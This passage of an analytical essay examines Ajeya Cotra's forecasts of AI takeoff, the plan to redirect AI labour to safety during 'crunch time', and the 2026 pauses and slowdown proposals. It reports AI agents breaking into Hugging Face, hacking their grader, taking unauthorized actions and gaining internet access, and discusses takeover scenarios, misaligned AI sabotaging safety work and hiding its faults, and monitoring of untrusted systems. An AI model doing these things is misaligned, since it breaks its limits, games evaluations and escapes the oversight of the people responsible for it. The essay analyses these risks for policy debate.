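The older record contains more forecasts that came too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years or perhaps ten. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has since admitted he was wrong about the job. A commenter on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* pointed out that in 2023 Amodei had predicted something much like AGI within two to three years. That period has passed, and AI still can't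 do every kind of intellectual work.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a takeoff during 2027, which they considered the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. However, the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

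More systematic evidence that forecasters expect AI progress too soon is thin. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 AI questions from 2021, which found only weak and inconclusive signs of this. Superforecasters have since expected progress too late. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in 2022 they gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060 and about a 1% chance of AGI by 2030. The 2026 panel's date of 2047 is based on a different definition, so comparing it with 2060 gives only a rough measure of how much such forecasters' views have changed.

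Hinton's mistake was about a job, while most of the recent surprises were about tests and mathematical problems. Radiologists read scans, but they also talk to doctors and patients and take responsibility for the result. Patel once said that models become more impressive as fast as optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict. Revenue has since weakened the second claim, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030 (Patel 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

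Early dates are therefore more credible for research done on computers than for whole occupations. Cotra's date of the early 2030s could be right for AI research but too early for "all intellectual work", which includes running the factories and mines that the later steps of her forecast need. If takeoff is slow, a delay of even a few years in automating that work would leave too little time before 2050.

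## What would follow if the forecast were right?

If AI speeds up technology as much as Cotra expects, whoever is six months ahead in AI could soon be decades or even centuries ahead in weapons. Cotra thinks people disagree about the dangers of AI mostly because they disagree about how fast the physical world will change once AI can do the thinking. Many people who aren't worried also expect AGI within ten years, but think it will change the world slowly.

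The table shows what a lead would be worth at three speeds if the follower took the same path as the leader. The first corresponds to annual growth rising from 2% to 2.5%, roughly what Cowen expects.

| Pace of technology relative to today | Value of a one-month lead in AI | Value of a six-month lead in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 5 weeks | 7.5 months |
| 20 times | 1.7 years | 10 years |
| 300 times | 25 years | 150 years |

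An army whose technology is seven and a half months newer has no great advantage, but one with a 150-year lead would be like today's armed forces facing those of the 1870s. The leader would still have to build the weapons, though. Rivals who saw the factories going up might steal the designs, or threaten nuclear war while their own weapons still worked.

Leads of several months already exist. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports Amodei's view that the American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months.

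A company could also become dangerously powerful. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a company far ahead of its rivals might keep its best models secret, use them to build better ones, and end up about as powerful as a nation-state. Close competition makes this harder, because investors want sales and customers can go elsewhere. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI starts to automate AI research, but she is very unsure what would happen next.

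The danger from AI itself also depends on how fast the takeoff is. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would first need a way to survive without them. Cotra thinks that in a fast takeoff, such an AI could easily create a plague and move itself onto tiny computers that copy themselves. In a slow takeoff, it would need human workers for longer, so people would have more time to notice the danger and respond.

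### Opposite policies, similar speeds

Cotra finds that people who expect AI to transform science and industry quickly usually fear it. They think AI might overturn society in about a year and would like to stretch that to perhaps ten. People who want to speed AI up tend to think its benefits will take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35.

Wiblin remarked that the two groups may want nearly the same speed, even though one pushes to go faster and the other to go slower. On Cotra's figures, their forecasts differ by a factor of 50 to 100, but their preferred timescales differ by a factor of only 3.5. Evidence about the default speed might therefore settle more of the policy argument than debating values would.

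### The plan for crunch time

Crunch time is Cotra's name for the period when AI is rapidly speeding up AI research but people can still control it. She thinks it might last about twelve months by default. Companies would put nearly all their AI workers on building better AI, but she wants them to move as many as possible to work that protects people from the next generation of AI.

Some AI systems would work on alignment, which means making AI honest, steerable and motivated to help people. Others would look for security flaws in power grids and weapons systems and fix them before attackers could use the same AI to find them. In biodefence, AI could help detect new diseases, develop treatments and, with robots, produce protective equipment. Cotra also hopes AI could help people make better collective decisions, for example by finding a division of space's resources that every major power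 prefers to a race.

She compares this to the police using cars to catch criminals who use cars. But cars didn't speed up every other technology within a year, so the police had decades to adapt.

The plan would also change how charities spend money. When Cotra spoke, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thinks most of it might buy AI labour instead in a few years. Chips might then be extremely expensive, so she suggested that a foundation could buy some in advance or invest in Nvidia, whose value would rise with chip prices. Neither would help much if AI companies refused to let outsiders use their best models.

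### How the plan could fail

People need to notice crunch time as it approaches, and it has to last at least about six months. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect it. The events of 2026 are mildly encouraging because outside evaluators detected Anthropic's faster progress while the company's researchers were still in charge, but those events don't rule out a sudden jump later.

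AI might also have the wrong skills. Cotra imagines systems that are excellent at AI research but poor at everything else, and that happen to find a design for a far more general and dangerous successor. AI's uneven record in 2026, when it proved famous theorems but couldn't plan a wedding, makes this worry more credible. She replies that much safety research is very similar to ordinary AI research, and that people could use AI that is good at improving AI to develop the missing skills. She is less confident about philosophy, negotiation and policy, where success is harder to recognise. She thinks people should start now on slow physical work, such as stockpiling masks and vaccines.

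People may also be unable to trust the AI. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with those of the people using it, would have reason to sabotage alignment research. Cotra points out that it would have the same reason to sabotage biodefence, or anything else that made people harder to overpower. Checking all its work would lose much of the speed, but leaving work unchecked might give it the power to take over. She is fairly optimistic that people can use monitoring and restrictions to get useful work out of early systems, even if those systems can't be fully trusted.

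Events during the year cast doubt on that optimism. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers. Cotra's plan would rely on AI workers of about that generation or the next.

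Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies won't redirect enough of their AI labour to safety. A company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety, because its rivals would be using theirs to get ahead. When she spoke, the companies had not said what share of their AI labour they would redirect. If they agreed to devote half of it to safety, they might break competition law, and a government that required the same would need inspectors expert enough to tell safety research from other AI research. She would rather see companies raise the share steadily as AI improves, so that none has to make a large change all at once.

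Cotra hopes for a pause just before an intelligence explosion, and sees her plan as a way to use that pause. She would like the transition from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI to take 10 or 20 years instead of one. But she would prefer many small steps to a ten-year halt, which might end in a sudden jump. Some progress during a slower transition could help, for example if it made AI better at biodefence without making it uncontrollable.

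### Which warnings has the public received?

To recognise crunch time, outsiders need to know what is happening inside AI companies. Companies usually publish test results when they release a model, but an unreleased model could already be speeding up their research. Cotra therefore asked for information about internal models and how companies use them.

| What Cotra asked for | What companies had provided by early December 2026 |
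|---|---|
| The best internal benchmark scores, every three months or so | Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models; OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 models |
| The share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | Anthropic gave the share of code that AI wrote; Google DeepMind said about 88% of changes still needed a person's help |
| Measured gains in productivity | Company estimates and staff surveys, and METR's assessment of Anthropic |
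| The most worrying cases of misaligned behaviour | Several companies reported break-ins by their models |
| The share of human and AI labour spent on safety | Anthropic said how many staff it had moved |

None of these fully meets her request. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to Semafor, but that figure doesn't show how often a person reviewed that code. Google DeepMind's figure comes closer, since it implies that about 12% of changes needed no human steering or contribution.

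Cotra expected companies to resist sharing such data, because signs of fast progress encourage rivals to copy them and signs of slow progress discourage investors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's prediction errors would help its competitors, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

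Cotra thinks benchmarks alone probably wouldn't persuade anyone to sound the alarm, because once models reach the top score on one set of tests, researchers write a harder set. She considers measured productivity the clearest warning, though it would come late.

Cotra approved of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both focus on transparency, including protection for employees who report dangers. Federal legislation had largely stalled, but Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

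Cotra would rather have the data published than sent only to officials. She doubts that a small government team could interpret it quickly enough, and thinks a real alarm would have to involve all of society, as the alarm over COVID did. The alarm would be more convincing if a well-known sceptic such as Narayanan examined the evidence and changed his mind. METR's assessment doesn't meet that standard, because Anthropic removed much of the evidence outsiders would need.

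### Attempts to slow down in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* linked the change to the difficulty of balancing safety with competition. By June, however, the company was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development.

After a series of break-ins by AI models, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help create a way to slow the most advanced AI if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and Pachocki signed and that both their companies endorsed the letter within hours.

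OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some of its work. Anthropic then paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited internet access. These pauses were short, and neither company stopped developing AI.

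In September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and that democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn much from current models, so an extra year or two of alignment research might greatly reduce the risk.

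Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI can improve AI. Parekh explains that companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. They also couldn't train or deploy models past certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety.

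On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

### How much time would a waiting period buy?

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security, so this is a small version of Cotra's plan. The company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

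Amodei recommends waiting much longer, 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) interprets the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

Suppose Cotra's twelve months of crunch time contained six generations of models, each needed to build the next. A 14-day wait after each would add less than three months in total. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, making the transition two to two and a half times as long. Cotra wants it to be at least ten times as long. Older models could presumably keep doing research during each wait, so the real delay might be shorter.

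Kokotajlo and his colleagues propose a far longer slowdown in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario he discussed in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion. Companies publish their AI research, and other countries and companies are allowed to catch up. AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years.

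Kokotajlo thinks the two countries could verify such a deal because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres. The verification equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But he and his colleagues put the probability of anything like Plan A at only 5% to 20%, and he sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens.

He argues that a few months would not be enough for alignment, because a clever AI could hide its faults until it was too late to correct them. A decade might be enough if researchers first built trustworthy AI that could do most of the alignment work. This is close to Cotra's plan but allows much more time.

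### The case against slowing down

If speed matters as much as Cotra thinks, falling behind could be disastrous. If technology advanced 300 years in one year, a country that paused for that year while its rival continued could end up 300 years behind. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He notes that even a six-week delay is long compared with the gaps between American companies.

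Kokotajlo replies that Chinese AI progress depends heavily on American progress, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. His argument about China's dependence is more plausible for a modest slowdown than for a long one, because China would have more reason to do its own research if it had nobody left to copy.

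A pause could also make a later race more dangerous. Companies might keep building data centres during the pause, and if the agreement then collapsed, they could restart with 10 to 100 times as much computing power. In that case, Plan A proposes destroying the data centres built since the agreement, but governments that had just stopped trusting each other might refuse.

Delay would also mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year. If faster medical progress could save one in ten of them, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths. A one-year delay would save more lives than that if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by a tenth of a percentage point, but someone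 who thinks AI poses no such danger would count only the deaths caused by delay.

Others distrust the people calling for restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting Amodei set the pace while his company is winning. Fudan University (2026) notes that Anthropic's June call for a slowdown came days after the company reportedly filed to sell shares, which led some observers to suspect a marketing motive. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told critics that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller competitors. His motives matter less if outsiders can check the results, which is a good reason to want independent evaluators.

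### Would a slowdown make the forecast wrong?

If the transition to vastly superhuman AI were slower, as Cotra wishes, the forecast might come true later than 2050. Suppose the transition began in 2032 and took ten years. If technology advanced at its usual pace until 2042, it would then have to advance 34 to 70 times as fast to match the change since the hunter-gatherer era by 2050. The required pace would be lower if AI was already speeding up technology during the transition, as she expects.

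Plan A, by contrast, would leave plenty of time. Its economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032 or 2033, and governments then limit growth to one doubling a year. Seventeen doublings between 2033 and 2050 would make the economy about 131,000 times as large, which exceeds DeLong's highest estimate of the rise since 8000 BC. Only 8% of Americans would have paid work by 2036 or 2037. These figures don't make Cotra's forecast more likely, because Plan A was written by people who already expect AI to transform the economy quickly. But they show how fast the world could change even under a plan to slow AI down.
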